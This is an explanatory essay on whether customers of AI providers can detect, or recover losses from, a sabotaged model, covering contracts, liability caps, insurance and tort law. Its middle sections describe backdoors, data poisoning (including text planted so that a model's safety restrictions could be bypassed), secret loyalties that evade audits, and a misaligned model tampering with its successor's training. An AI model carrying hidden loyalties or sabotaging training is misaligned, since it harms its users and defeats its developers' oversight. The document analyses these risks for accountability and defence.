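# How Frontier AI Providers Answer to Their Customers, and Why That Does Not Prove a Model Is Free of Sabotage

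## What does a customer trust when it buys access to a model?

A large language model is a program that answers written requests with text, software code or commands for other programs. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developer adjusts by training it on huge quantities of text and worked examples. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI train many of the leading commercial models. Some developers publish weights for anyone to download, but most organisations that build on a leading model never have a copy of its weights. They pay to send requests over the internet to machines run by the provider or a partner cloud company.

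A customer that buys access to a model sees what it sends and what comes back, but very little in between. The provider chose the training material, assembled the training software, and can change the model without changing the product name. If something goes wrong, the customer must rely on its contract, the courts, the provider's wish to keep the customer, outside audits, or the provider's published safety documents. How much these help depends largely on what went wrong, and they are least reliable when the cause is sabotage, a deliberate and concealed change that makes a model work against the people who use it.

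### One request and what lies behind it

In a fictional example, a software company pays $600,000 a year for a coding agent, a model connected to programs that let it read files, edit them and run commands. One of the company's developers asks the agent to add a password-reset page to the product.

The developer's sentence is only a small part of what reaches the model. The agent's software puts standing instructions (the system prompt) in front of it, which the developer normally doesn't see. It also attaches descriptions of the tools the model may call and extracts from the company's own code. All of this goes to the provider's network, where a gateway selects the model version that will handle it. Routing rules can send a customer's traffic to another version without changing either model (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). Serving software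 then runs the weights on specialised chips, often rounding each number to save memory, which can lower accuracy on delicate tasks. Filters may block or rewrite the answer before it leaves the provider. If the answer contains an instruction to use a tool, the agent's software carries it out and sends the result back along the same path, and the cycle repeats until the new page is built.

All of that happens in seconds or minutes, but the layers beneath the weights took months to build. They include the public and private text in the training data, the labels and rankings that people or other models attached to it, and the training code that turned these into a finished model. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish things that people write, such as scripts, prompts and filter rules, from things that training produces. A competent reader can work out what a script will do by reading it, but nobody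 can do that with a file of weights.

The two researchers assembled a reference system from 48 open-source projects and found that it depended on 11,508 software packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. The large providers keep their systems private, so these figures can only suggest the order of magnitude, but they show how much there is to attack besides the model. Early in 2026 intruders got into the automated build system of LiteLLM, a tool that developers use to connect their software to models, and published a backdoored release that stole cloud credentials and access keys from the machines that installed it.

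### Three ways to buy the same model

The fictional company could buy directly from the firm that trains and runs the model. It could instead buy through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose platforms offer other developers' models alongside their own. Its contract is then normally with the cloud company, which may also run the serving software and some of the filters. Or it could buy a finished coding product from a smaller firm that pays for one or more models. That firm picks the model, chooses the tools and writes the hidden instructions. The customer may have no contract with the company that trained the model, and may not know which company that is.

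Each additional firm between developer and customer is another point at which information about risks can fail to get through. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), which deals with organisations that must answer to a regulator for the AI they use, gives several reasons. Suppliers keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Some risks also arise from the way several firms' components interact, and appear only once the customer uses the system. The paper favours dividing responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. Under that test, responsibility for a flaw in the weights would fall on the company that trained them, which in the third route is the firm furthest from the customer.

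Customers cannot easily reconstruct the supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to identify relationships between about 9,700 organisations. Some firms hold several positions at once, such as a cloud company that also trains models and sells applications. The paper cautions that public documents omit private deals, and a reseller's agreement to run another company's model is likely to be private.

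### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens set this standard for European public bodies, but it fits a commercial supplier well enough. It is stricter than everyday usage, in which a company that publishes a lot about itself counts as accountable.

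Two of his refinements bear on model providers. He does not require the forum to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act. A customer with no power to punish a provider could therefore still hold it to account, as long as a court, a regulator or other buyers would respond to what the customer found. He also argues that transparency is not enough, because information released to the public may not lead to scrutiny by anyone in particular. A provider's system card, which reports a model's tests and risks, gives a customer material for questions but does not oblige the provider to answer them.

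Accountability in this sense also comes after the fact. An actor explains something that has already happened, which requires someone to have noticed it. Outages and wrong invoices are easy to notice, but sabotage is concealed by definition, and the provider may know no more about it than the customer does.

### Defect, breach or sabotage

Suppose the agent leaves a check out of the password-reset page, and months later attackers use the gap to take over accounts in the company's product. Repairs cost $3 million, and the company loses another $17 million in profit as customers leave. The $20 million total is more than thirty times what the company pays for the agent in a year. Lawyers would call the lost profit indirect loss because it follows from the first damage, and how much of either sum the company recovers depends heavily on that distinction.

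The check could be missing for three reasons. It may be an accidental defect, because models learn from human-written code that contains mistakes and also make their own. Updates can also introduce defects. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a well-known test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months. A customer affected by such an update can undo its own changes but not the provider's.

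It may be a security breach, in which an intruder got into some system along the chain. Many breaches compromise confidentiality, through the theft of data or model weights, without changing the model's behaviour. The LiteLLM attackers, for example, wanted credentials, which somebody could have used to alter the company's code without touching a model.

A customer that buys access to a model also trusts that nobody has sabotaged it. The relevant security term is integrity, which *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise a system's behaviour. The definition needs the word "secret" because an executive who orders a hidden change has in a sense authorised it. An intruder who replaces the weights commits both a breach and sabotage, but an employee with legitimate access can sabotage a model without breaking into anything.

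Suppose the flaw in the company's page was in fact sabotage. The page would not reveal this, because sabotage differs from a defect in intent and concealment, and neither is visible in a missing line of code. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional scenario, set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives poison a coding agent so that it writes subtle bugs when it detects signs of American software. The operatives keep the rate of bugs within the normal range for AI-written code, and nine months pass before anyone finds out. Because sabotage can be hidden among ordinary bugs in this way, a single flaw, or even a dozen, would prove very little.

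### What a saboteur can do to a model

The crudest form of sabotage is degraded performance, in which a model reasons less well or wastes computing power. Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" only for this and call the other forms "subversion", though the ordinary meaning of "sabotage" covers both. They rate degradation as fairly easy to catch, since developers measure capability constantly. A steady political slant is also relatively easy to find, because evaluators can ask the same sensitive questions repeatedly.

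A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input, the trigger. The trigger could be a phrase, a variable name or a combination of signs that never occurs in the provider's own tests. Of the several ways to install a backdoor, poisoning takes the fewest resources. The attacker plants material where a developer will collect it as training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. They also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They infer that a small number may be enough for a model of any size, though the experiment tested only that range.

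Secret loyalty is the most ambitious form of sabotage. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) applies the term to a model that someone has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* compares such a model to a human spy. The research agenda sorts loyalties by how widely they activate and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A backdoor activates narrowly and leaves the model little freedom. At the other extreme, the model would treat every conversation as a possible opportunity to advance the actor's interests and work out for itself how to do so.

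So far researchers have built only narrow secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to encourage extreme acts that would favour one politician, but only when a user already showed extreme views pointing that way. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not. An ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor, trained for comparison, reached nearly 100% with fewer than a thousand training samples, so a more flexible trigger evidently makes an attack less reliable. Whether anyone can yet install a broad loyalty is an open question. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme on somebody's behalf, though they expected this might change soon.

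A case from 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell loyalty from accidental behavior. Users found that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up the stated views of Elon Musk, who controls the company, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. The research agenda takes no position on xAI's explanation and uses the case only to illustrate what such a loyalty could look like from outside.

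### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely saboteurs. States have money, skilled staff and a record of attacks on industrial and nuclear facilities, and the main deterrent is the diplomatic damage they would suffer if discovered. Any outsider can try to poison public data but can't control the result, because the provider's filters may discard the planted text. Terrorist groups would mostly be limited to this method. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that criminal gangs would attempt sabotage, because ransomware and data theft pay better.

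Employees are better placed than outsiders to tamper with training data. Later stages of training rely mostly on private data, which employees can reach. They can also study the filters and write material that gets past them. Executives can often also override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review that ought to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne mention Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as reminders that company leaders sometimes deceive. None of this is evidence that any model provider has done so.

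The last possible source of sabotage is a misaligned model, meaning one that has acquired goals its developer did not intend. Providers already use their models to write code, and many aim to hand over parts of AI research as well. That would give a misaligned model chances to tamper with the training of its successor, and the sabotage might happen without any person intending it.

How much the fictional company can trust the provider's explanation depends on who the saboteur is. If a foreign state poisoned public data, the provider is also a victim, though perhaps a careless one. It has reasons to find the cause and some reasons to keep quiet about it. If a senior executive ordered the change, the people drafting the explanation may report to that executive. An employee could also install a loyalty that benefits someone else, such as a government or a competitor.

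### Why ordinary software checks carry over badly

Programmers worried about suppliers whose work they could not inspect long before language models existed. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), a lecture by one of the creators of the Unix operating system, is the classic statement of this worry. Its example is the compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code computers run. The C compiler was itself written in C, so the old version translated the source code of each new one.

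Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a password that only he knew. Anybody reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a compiler. He could then translate the altered source once, install the result and delete his changes from the source. After that, the source code was clean, but every compiler people built from it still carried the flaw. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

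In 2020, customers of SolarWinds were in a comparable position. The Texas company sold network-monitoring software called Orion, which the US government used widely. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped investigate, reports in its technical analysis *SUNSPOT* that attackers planted a program on the server that built Orion. The program checked every second whether a build was running. When it found one, it swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then restored the original after the build finished. SolarWinds then digitally signed the finished software and sent it out as a normal update (Krebs on Security, 2021).

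The US Government Accountability Office, in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), attributed the campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the update, but later said that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. SolarWinds learned of the backdoor from FireEye, a security company that had detected an intruder in its own systems in November 2020, about nine months after the attackers started inserting the code.

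Software engineers have a good defense against this kind of attack, called the reproducible build. If the same source code always yields exactly the same program, an outsider can repeat the build and compare hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. In practice, any change to a file changes its hash. If outsiders had been able to rebuild Orion from the clean source, the mismatch would have exposed the tampering.

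Training does not allow this comparison, because chips finish their work in varying order and tiny rounding differences build up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that if an attacker got into a provider's training system and produced a backdoored model, the file would still have valid signatures, and a clean second run that failed to match it would prove nothing. Under existing schemes for signing each step of production, the customer has to trust whoever signs instead of the file. Thompson's example at least had readable source code to compare with the finished program. The nearest equivalent for a model is its training data and code, which providers seldom show to customers and which would not reveal the model's behaviour even to someone who read all of it.

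A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since someone recorded its hash. This helps against one attack on Banerjee and Aarne's list, in which an intruder replaces a provider's genuine weights with a poisoned copy, and they recommend signed checkpoints to guard against it. But if the sabotage took place during training, the recorded hash comes from the sabotaged file and will still match. The fictional company cannot make even this comparison, because it never receives the weights. Methods that would give a customer some evidence of which model answered, and how its developer made it, only partly exist.

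The company also cannot learn much from other customers. The SolarWinds attackers hacked fewer than 1% of the organisations that had received the malicious update, and someone who sabotaged a model could likewise use a trigger to target only a few customers. Thousands of firms could use the same sabotaged coding agent for years and truthfully report no trouble.

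## What can a customer recover under its contract?

If the fictional company bought its coding agent directly from OpenAI on the standard terms, its contract is the Services Agreement, which OpenAI introduced for businesses and developers in May 2025. A revised version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' terms.

OpenAI's clauses on what a customer can recover seem to have changed little since 2025. In the version that the US government's purchasing agency approved for itself in April 2026, OpenAI kept almost all of their wording and added a few concessions. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the exceptions to the liability cap (the most one side can have to pay under the contract) from the current public version, and they match the May 2025 text.

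To recover anything, the company has to show that OpenAI broke a promise. It can then claim only the kinds of loss that the contract allows, and the cap limits how much of that loss it can recover.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's main promise about quality, in clause 12.1, is that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". The documentation is whatever OpenAI gives the customer or publishes about the service, so a lawyer might try to argue that it includes a system card. A customer could therefore compare the model's behaviour with OpenAI's own description of it. But one missing check in a page of code is unlikely to contradict a general description of what a model can do.

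Beyond that, the customer takes the service "as is". In clause 12.2 OpenAI declines to promise that the service will suit the customer's purpose, that anyone will correct defects, or that "Customer Content" will be accurate. Customer Content means both the customer's requests and the answers it receives, including the code the agent wrote, and OpenAI disclaims all liability for it. Clause 4.3 makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether they are accurate and fit for its purpose. If the missing check was an ordinary mistake, these clauses could leave the company with no claim.

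The company would have a better argument if the model had been sabotaged. A model that someone altered to harm its users hardly matches documentation that presents it as a coding assistant, so the company could say that its complaint concerns the service itself and not one piece of output. But it would have to prove the alteration, starting with only the flawed page as evidence.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add a section on agents and override the Services Agreement wherever the two conflict. Section 14 covers "dots" and related features that act on a user's behalf. Users decide what access, authority and instructions an agent gets, and they are responsible for what it does. They must also supervise it in proportion to the risk, including by setting limits and reviewing its actions.

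In section 14 the user is "responsible", whereas elsewhere OpenAI uses "solely responsible" for a customer's use of outputs and for actions that users take through third-party apps connected to ChatGPT. A customer's lawyer could argue that the milder wording leaves OpenAI with some responsibility for its agents. The argument would not help the fictional company much, because code written by an agent is still output and clause 4.3 applies to it. The duty to supervise could even count against the company, since its own reviewers presumably approved the password-reset page. That would be harsh in a sabotage case, because a competent saboteur would choose bugs that reviewers tend to miss.

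### Who covers whom when outsiders sue

The contract also contains indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses when a third party sues. In clause 13.1, OpenAI promises to cover claims that its services infringe somebody's intellectual property, and the Service Terms extend this to claims about the output, such as a claim that the agent copied protected code. The cap does not apply to this protection. But the protection excludes output that the customer has modified or combined with products from elsewhere, which leaves a large gap for programmers because most generated code is used that way.

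None of this helps with the password-reset page. If the people whose accounts the attackers took over sue the fictional company, they will complain about lost money or exposed data, which OpenAI has not promised to cover.

The customer's promise to OpenAI is wider. Under clause 13.2, the customer covers third-party claims related to Customer Content or to applications it builds on OpenAI's API. If the account holders sued OpenAI instead, OpenAI could ask the fictional company to pay the damages and legal fees by arguing that the page was Customer Content. The liability cap doesn't apply to either party's indemnities, so OpenAI's claim against the company would be unlimited, while the company's own claim would be capped at a year's fees. An arbitrator might well refuse to make a customer pay for a provider's deliberate wrongdoing, but the clause has no exception for it. Federal agencies don't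 face this problem because OpenAI left clause 13.2 blank in the version for government buyers.

### What the fictional company would get

Two clauses of the OpenAI agreement reduce what the company can claim for its $3 million in repairs and $17 million in lost profit. Clause 14.1 rules out indirect loss and names lost profits as an example. Clause 14.2 limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid OpenAI in the twelve months before "the event giving rise to liability". This company paid $600,000 in that period. The two clauses have different exceptions.

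If an ordinary defect caused the loss, the company cannot recover its lost profit. If it can show that the provider broke a promise and that the repairs count as direct loss, it has a $3 million claim, but the cap limits recovery to $600,000, or 3% of its total loss.

If a security failure caused the loss, the company may be able to show that OpenAI broke clause 5.1, its promise to follow a published set of security measures. The ban on recovering indirect loss does not apply to that breach, so the whole $20 million would count toward the claim. The cap still applies, though, so the company would again get $600,000. The exception only helps a customer whose direct losses are smaller than its annual fees. If the repairs had cost $100,000, for example, the company could have added lost profit to raise its claim to $600,000.

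Gross negligence and wilful misconduct are on both lists. If the company proves either, it can claim the full $20 million.

| Cause of the flaw | Loss that counts | Most the company can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary defect | $3 million | $600,000 |
| OpenAI broke its security promises | $20 million | $600,000 |
| OpenAI's gross negligence or wilful misconduct | $20 million | $20 million |
| Any cause, if the agent was a beta service | None | Nothing |

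The last row comes from clause 12.3, in which OpenAI accepts no liability for services it labels alpha, beta, preview, early access or evaluation. OpenAI adds that these services have not gone through the same security measures and audits as its other services. A customer that tries a new agent as soon as it comes out may be using it on these terms.

Even $600,000 is uncertain, because the cap depends on the date of the event that gave rise to liability. That date is usually clear for an outage, but for sabotage it could be the day someone altered the model, the day the agent wrote the page, or the day attackers found the gap. If the company paid $50,000 a month and the agent wrote the page after three payments, the cap could be $150,000. If the alteration came before the company signed up, OpenAI could argue that the company had paid nothing in the relevant twelve months. I doubt many arbitrators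 would accept that, but the wording leaves room for it. The cap also applies to total liability under the agreement, so a second incident would not obviously bring a second $600,000.

A customer can ask for a higher cap in the signed order form, which takes priority over the standard agreement. But a cap high enough to cover the fictional company's whole loss would be a lot to ask for on a $600,000 account. The federal government has far more bargaining power, and in its version of the agreement OpenAI removed the cap for fraud and for injury or death caused by negligence. OpenAI kept the twelve-month limit for other losses.

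### Whose misconduct counts

The exception in clause 14 covers "a party's" gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the party here is OpenAI as a company. California law governs the agreement for customers outside Europe. California courts describe gross negligence as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from what a reasonably careful person would do. Wilful misconduct is, roughly, deliberate wrongdoing. In a sabotage case, the customer has to show that the provider itself committed the wrongdoing.

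A customer's claim would have the best chance if a senior executive had ordered the change to the model, since a company acts through the people who run it. The claim would be much harder to win if an engineer had tampered with training data on behalf of a foreign government. OpenAI would say, with some justification, that the engineer had betrayed it too. The customer might reply that employers are often liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work, and OpenAI would answer that spying for someone else is not part of the job.

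The wording of the agreement slightly favours OpenAI on this point. In clause 7.3, each side accepts responsibility for breaches of confidentiality by its employees, contractors and agents. Clause 14 doesn't say the same about misconduct, and a lawyer for OpenAI would argue that the drafters left it out deliberately.

The customer could then argue instead that OpenAI was grossly negligent in giving one employee far too much unsupervised access. It would also have to rely on gross negligence if outsiders had poisoned public data or an earlier model had tampered with its successor's training, because there may be no human wrongdoer inside the company. In each case the customer has to show an extreme departure from ordinary care, which is difficult while developers have no settled standard for protecting a training run against sabotage. A provider that did what its competitors did would have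 a reasonable defence, even if all of them were doing too little.

### Who holds the evidence

The provider holds nearly all the evidence that could prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct, including training records, access logs and internal messages. The customer has the flawed code and perhaps its own record of requests and answers. OpenAI does not promise in the Services Agreement to tell customers if someone has tampered with a model, though it sets out its security measures in a separate document.

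Customers also face limits on how far they can investigate a model themselves. Clause 3.3 of the OpenAI agreement forbids reverse engineering, which OpenAI defines to include any attempt to discover the underlying components of its services, algorithms and systems. The clause probably allows a customer to put thousands of questions to a model to see how it behaves, but probably not to try to extract its hidden instructions or reconstruct part of the weights. A customer that breaks clause 3.3 also loses its protection against claims for indirect loss, so an investigation that goes too far could leave it owing OpenAI money.

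Disputes go to arbitration, a private process in which both sides accept the decision of someone other than a judge. Under clause 15, the parties must first spend up to sixty days trying to settle. A single arbitrator from the firm National Arbitration and Mediation then decides the case, in San Francisco or by telephone, by video or on written submissions alone. Arbitrators generally let the parties demand fewer documents from each other than American courts do. This makes disputes cheaper and may suit both sides in a disagreement over an invoice, but it is a serious handicap for a customer whose whole case depends on the provider's files.

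The agreement also makes it hard for customers to pool what they know. It requires each customer to bring its dispute individually and rules out class actions. If 25 or more claimants with the same or similar lawyers file much the same complaint within ninety days, the arbitration firm can hear them in batches of up to fifty. But sabotage with a narrow trigger might not harm 25 customers, and those it did harm would have to find one another first. Clause 10 makes that harder by barring each side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. A customer could presumably still publish details of a bug, but naming the supplier it blamed would be riskier.

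### How Delta argued past a cap

Delta Air Lines tried to get past a liability cap without access to its supplier's files. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the firm's liability in the single-digit millions of dollars.

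Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. The cap would have limited an ordinary claim for breach of contract, so the airline also alleged gross negligence and computer trespass, which means interfering with someone's computers without permission. Its most damaging allegation was that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer before sending it to everybody. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta had alleged enough for the gross negligence and trespass claims to go forward, along with a narrower claim of fraud. She did not decide whether CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent.

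The fictional company would have a much harder time writing that complaint. The CrowdStrike failure happened everywhere on the same morning, nobody disputed which update had caused it, and CrowdStrike itself published an account of the technical error within weeks. Delta could therefore point to a specific precaution that CrowdStrike had not taken. The victim of a sabotaged model may not know that anyone altered it, and can't name the precaution that would have prevented the sabotage without knowing how it was done. Delta also had the advantage of a public hearing before a judge, whereas OpenAI's standard terms would have sent the dispute to an arbitrator.

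### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's standard business terms date from June 2025 and were still in force in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas. They too cap liability at twelve months' fees and exclude lost profits, according to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability Cap*, and they send disputes to arbitration. The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government bodies that buy through Carahsoft, a software reseller, gives more detail, though some of its terms may be special to government buyers.

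In that version, gross negligence and wilful misconduct lift the cap only where they cause injury or death. To recover more than the cap for a purely financial loss like the fictional company's, the customer would have to prove fraud or rely on a law that overrides the contract. An executive who hid a deliberate change while the company published a reassuring model card might well meet the test for fraud, but an engineer's tampering without the knowledge of Anthropic's management almost certainly would not. A customer with OpenAI's terms is better placed on this point.

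Anthropic's warranty is more useful in a sabotage case. Anthropic guarantees government customers that its services "have been developed and are intended to operate" in accordance with the model card, a document much like a system card. If someone had tampered with training, a customer could argue that Anthropic had not developed the model as the card describes, though much would depend on how specific the card was about training. The promise about intended operation is weaker, because a model can work against its users while its maker sincerely intends it to work as described. Anthropic also guarantees that the overall security of its services will not materially decrease during the order. OpenAI instead lets the customer leave if that happens.

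The two companies also differ in what they ask of the customer. Under the government version, the customer covers Anthropic against claims about the customer's own inputs or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules, unless the customer is a federal agency that the law bars from making this promise. The agent's flawed page is an output, so it would not trigger this promise, though it might trigger the customer's promise under OpenAI's clause 13.2. The customer must still decide whether outputs suit its purpose and when a person should check them.

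For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability to $1,000 or the previous twelve months' fees, whichever is less. The fictional company could therefore recover at most 0.005% of its $20 million loss. OpenAI limits its liability for beta services to zero, so the two limits are practically the same for a loss of this size.

Google and Microsoft sell models mainly through their cloud businesses, under general terms they wrote for all kinds of software. The terms in force in 2024 excluded lost profits and limited what a subscriber could recover to roughly a year's fees. In 2023, both companies also promised to defend customers against copyright claims over generated output, subject to conditions.

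Caps of this kind long predate language models. A single bug in a software product can harm thousands of customers on the same day, so a supplier that accepted each customer's full loss could go bankrupt over one bad update. It could charge more to cover the risk, but most customers would rather have the lower price. This reasoning is sound enough for accidents but much weaker for sabotage ordered from inside the company, because the customer would then be accepting a discount in return for releasing the provider from liability for its own dishonesty. OpenAI's exception for wilful misconduct reflects this difference, but it helps only customers that can prove their case.

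### When another company stands in between

The fictional company may have bought the agent through a cloud platform or a smaller firm, and its contract would then be with that seller. Anthropic says it isn't responsible for the marketplaces that offer its models, and that Amazon and Google host and manage Bedrock and Vertex AI themselves. If something went wrong, the cloud company could blame the model's weights and Anthropic could blame the cloud company's serving software, and the customer would have no way to tell which was right.

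Buying through a reseller can also lower the cap. Under Anthropic's terms for customers of the reseller Carahsoft, the cap is what Carahsoft paid Anthropic for the customer's use, so the reseller's margin doesn't count. If a customer paid $600,000 and the reseller kept 10%, the cap would be $540,000.

A smaller firm that builds its own coding product on another company's model is in a worse position than a reseller. Suppose it has twenty customers who each pay $600,000 a year, it pays OpenAI $4 million a year for the model, and every contract in the chain caps liability at twelve months of fees. If sabotage harms all twenty customers, the firm could owe them a total of $12 million and recover no more than $4 million from OpenAI. It would have to cover the other $8 million itself, and it might not have the money. OpenAI could also dispute the $4 million by arguing that compensation paid to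 the firm's customers is indirect loss.

The customers can't claim directly against OpenAI under the coding firm's contract, because clause 16.10 gives outsiders no rights under it. If they sued OpenAI on some other ground, OpenAI could claim against the coding firm under clause 13.2, since the case would concern an application the firm had built on OpenAI's interface. The firm would then pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own, with no cap on the bill. It could end up bearing most of the cost, though it has the least money of any company in the chain and no control over the model's training.

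### What insurance adds

A customer that can't recover its losses from its supplier may turn to an insurer. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, wrote optional clauses that insurers can use from January 2026 to exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain other harms to outsiders, so they would have covered little of the fictional company's lost profit even without the exclusion.

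Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market were offering a policy developed by a start-up called Armilla. It pays when an AI tool performs much worse than it did at the outset, for instance when its accuracy falls well below the level the insurer first measured. This is useful for a customer whose chatbot deteriorates after an update. But a backdoor that activates for only a few customers would barely change the model's average performance, so a sabotaged model could pass the insurer's measurements every year.

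Cyber insurance, which covers losses from attacks on computer systems, seems more promising but may not cover losses from a sabotaged model. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required its underwriters' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair another state's security or ability to function. A few bugs in one company's product would probably still be covered, but a foreign state that sabotaged a widely used coding agent might do enough damage to trigger the exclusion. The customer may also have to show that a computer system was attacked, which is difficult if the code came from a model the customer chose to use and its own reviewers approved the code.

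An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the customer's right to sue the provider, but the liability cap in the customer's contract still applies. The insurer therefore has to set its premiums on the assumption that it will recover very little from the provider. It also has no more access to the provider's training records than the customer does.

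## When does the law make a provider pay regardless of the contract?

A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. If a sabotaged model leads to a hospital patient's injury, the patient, who never accepted the provider's terms, can still sue. The claim would fall under tort law, which makes people pay for certain harms they do to others, with or without a contract. The fictional company can also try a tort claim, but American courts treat a business that has lost money very differently from a person with a physical injury.

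### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a maker of medical pumps uses the coding agent, the agent leaves out a check on the dose, and a patient receives too much medicine. To win a negligence claim against the provider, the patient has to prove that the provider owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, that the patient suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the provider's failure caused the injury. Keith (2026) sets out these four elements in *Panel*, a report on a Washington discussion of rogue AI agents.

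Courts readily accept that a company owes some care to people its product could foreseeably injure. Deciding which precautions are reasonable is harder. Taking the same precautions as its competitors would help a provider against a claim of gross negligence, but it doesn't always defeat an ordinary negligence claim. In 1932 a federal appeals court made tugboat owners pay for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs had them at the time. A judge could likewise find a provider careless for letting one engineer change training data without review, even if every other developer allowed it.

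The patient may not have to prove carelessness if the model counts as a product. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries that its defective product causes, however careful it was. One kind of defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a hidden crack in a glass bottle. A model that an intruder has secretly altered seems to have this kind of defect, since the provider never intended the change. If an executive ordered the alteration, the model would match its maker's design, and the patient would have to argue that the design itself was unreasonably dangerous. Both arguments are untested.

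American judges have only begun to decide whether AI software is a product. Megan Garcia brought the best-known case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, in a federal court in Florida in 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on the company's app, Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward, including product liability claims about the app's design, but not claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component. That part of the ruling matters to model providers because many of their models reach the public inside other companies' products. The case never reached trial, and in January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. The ruling therefore remains an early decision by one trial judge, which other judges need not follow.

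### Why a business that lost only money usually fails

The fictional company lost $20 million, but nobody was injured and nothing physical broke. In most American states, it would face the economic-loss rule, which generally bars a business from using negligence or product liability to recover purely financial losses. The California Supreme Court explained the reasoning in Seely v. White Motor Company (1965), a case about a truck that bounced violently on the road. The owner could recover his lost profits because the manufacturer had broken a written warranty, but the court said he could not have done so through strict liability. A buyer and a seller can bargain over how well a truck will perform and set the price accordingly, but a pedestrian hit by the truck has no chance to bargain.

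Liability caps would mean little if buyers could recover in tort everything their contracts excluded. This is a fair reason to apply the rule to two companies with lawyers, though it assumes the buyer knew roughly what risk it was accepting.

California courts also apply the rule to people who had no chance to negotiate a contract with the defendant. When a gas storage well near Los Angeles leaked for months from October 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local businesses lost much of their trade. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court refused to let those businesses recover their lost income from the gas company, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit who could recover once courts began compensating people for purely financial losses from an accident. People who lost money when attackers took over their accounts in the fictional company's product would face the same objection.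 They would have a better claim if the attackers had damaged their property, but courts disagree about whether lost data counts as property damage.

The rule is much weaker when the provider has been dishonest. In Rattagan v. Uber (2024), the California Supreme Court said that one party to a contract can sue the other for fraudulent concealment if the duty to be honest is independent of the contract and the deceit creates a risk that the parties could not reasonably have had in mind. A provider whose leaders secretly trained a coding agent to harm its users would seem to meet that test easily.

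California law also limits how far a cap can protect such a provider. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code makes contracts unenforceable if they excuse someone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to others. In New England Country Foods v. VanLaw (2025), a barbecue-sauce company accused its manufacturer of trying to copy its product, and the manufacturer relied on a clause that limited damages. The state's Supreme Court held that such a clause cannot limit damages for wilful injury, although it can limit them for an ordinary breach of contract. A provider whose executives ordered the sabotage therefore probably could not rely on its cap, whatever exceptions the contract listed.

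### What the new European rules change

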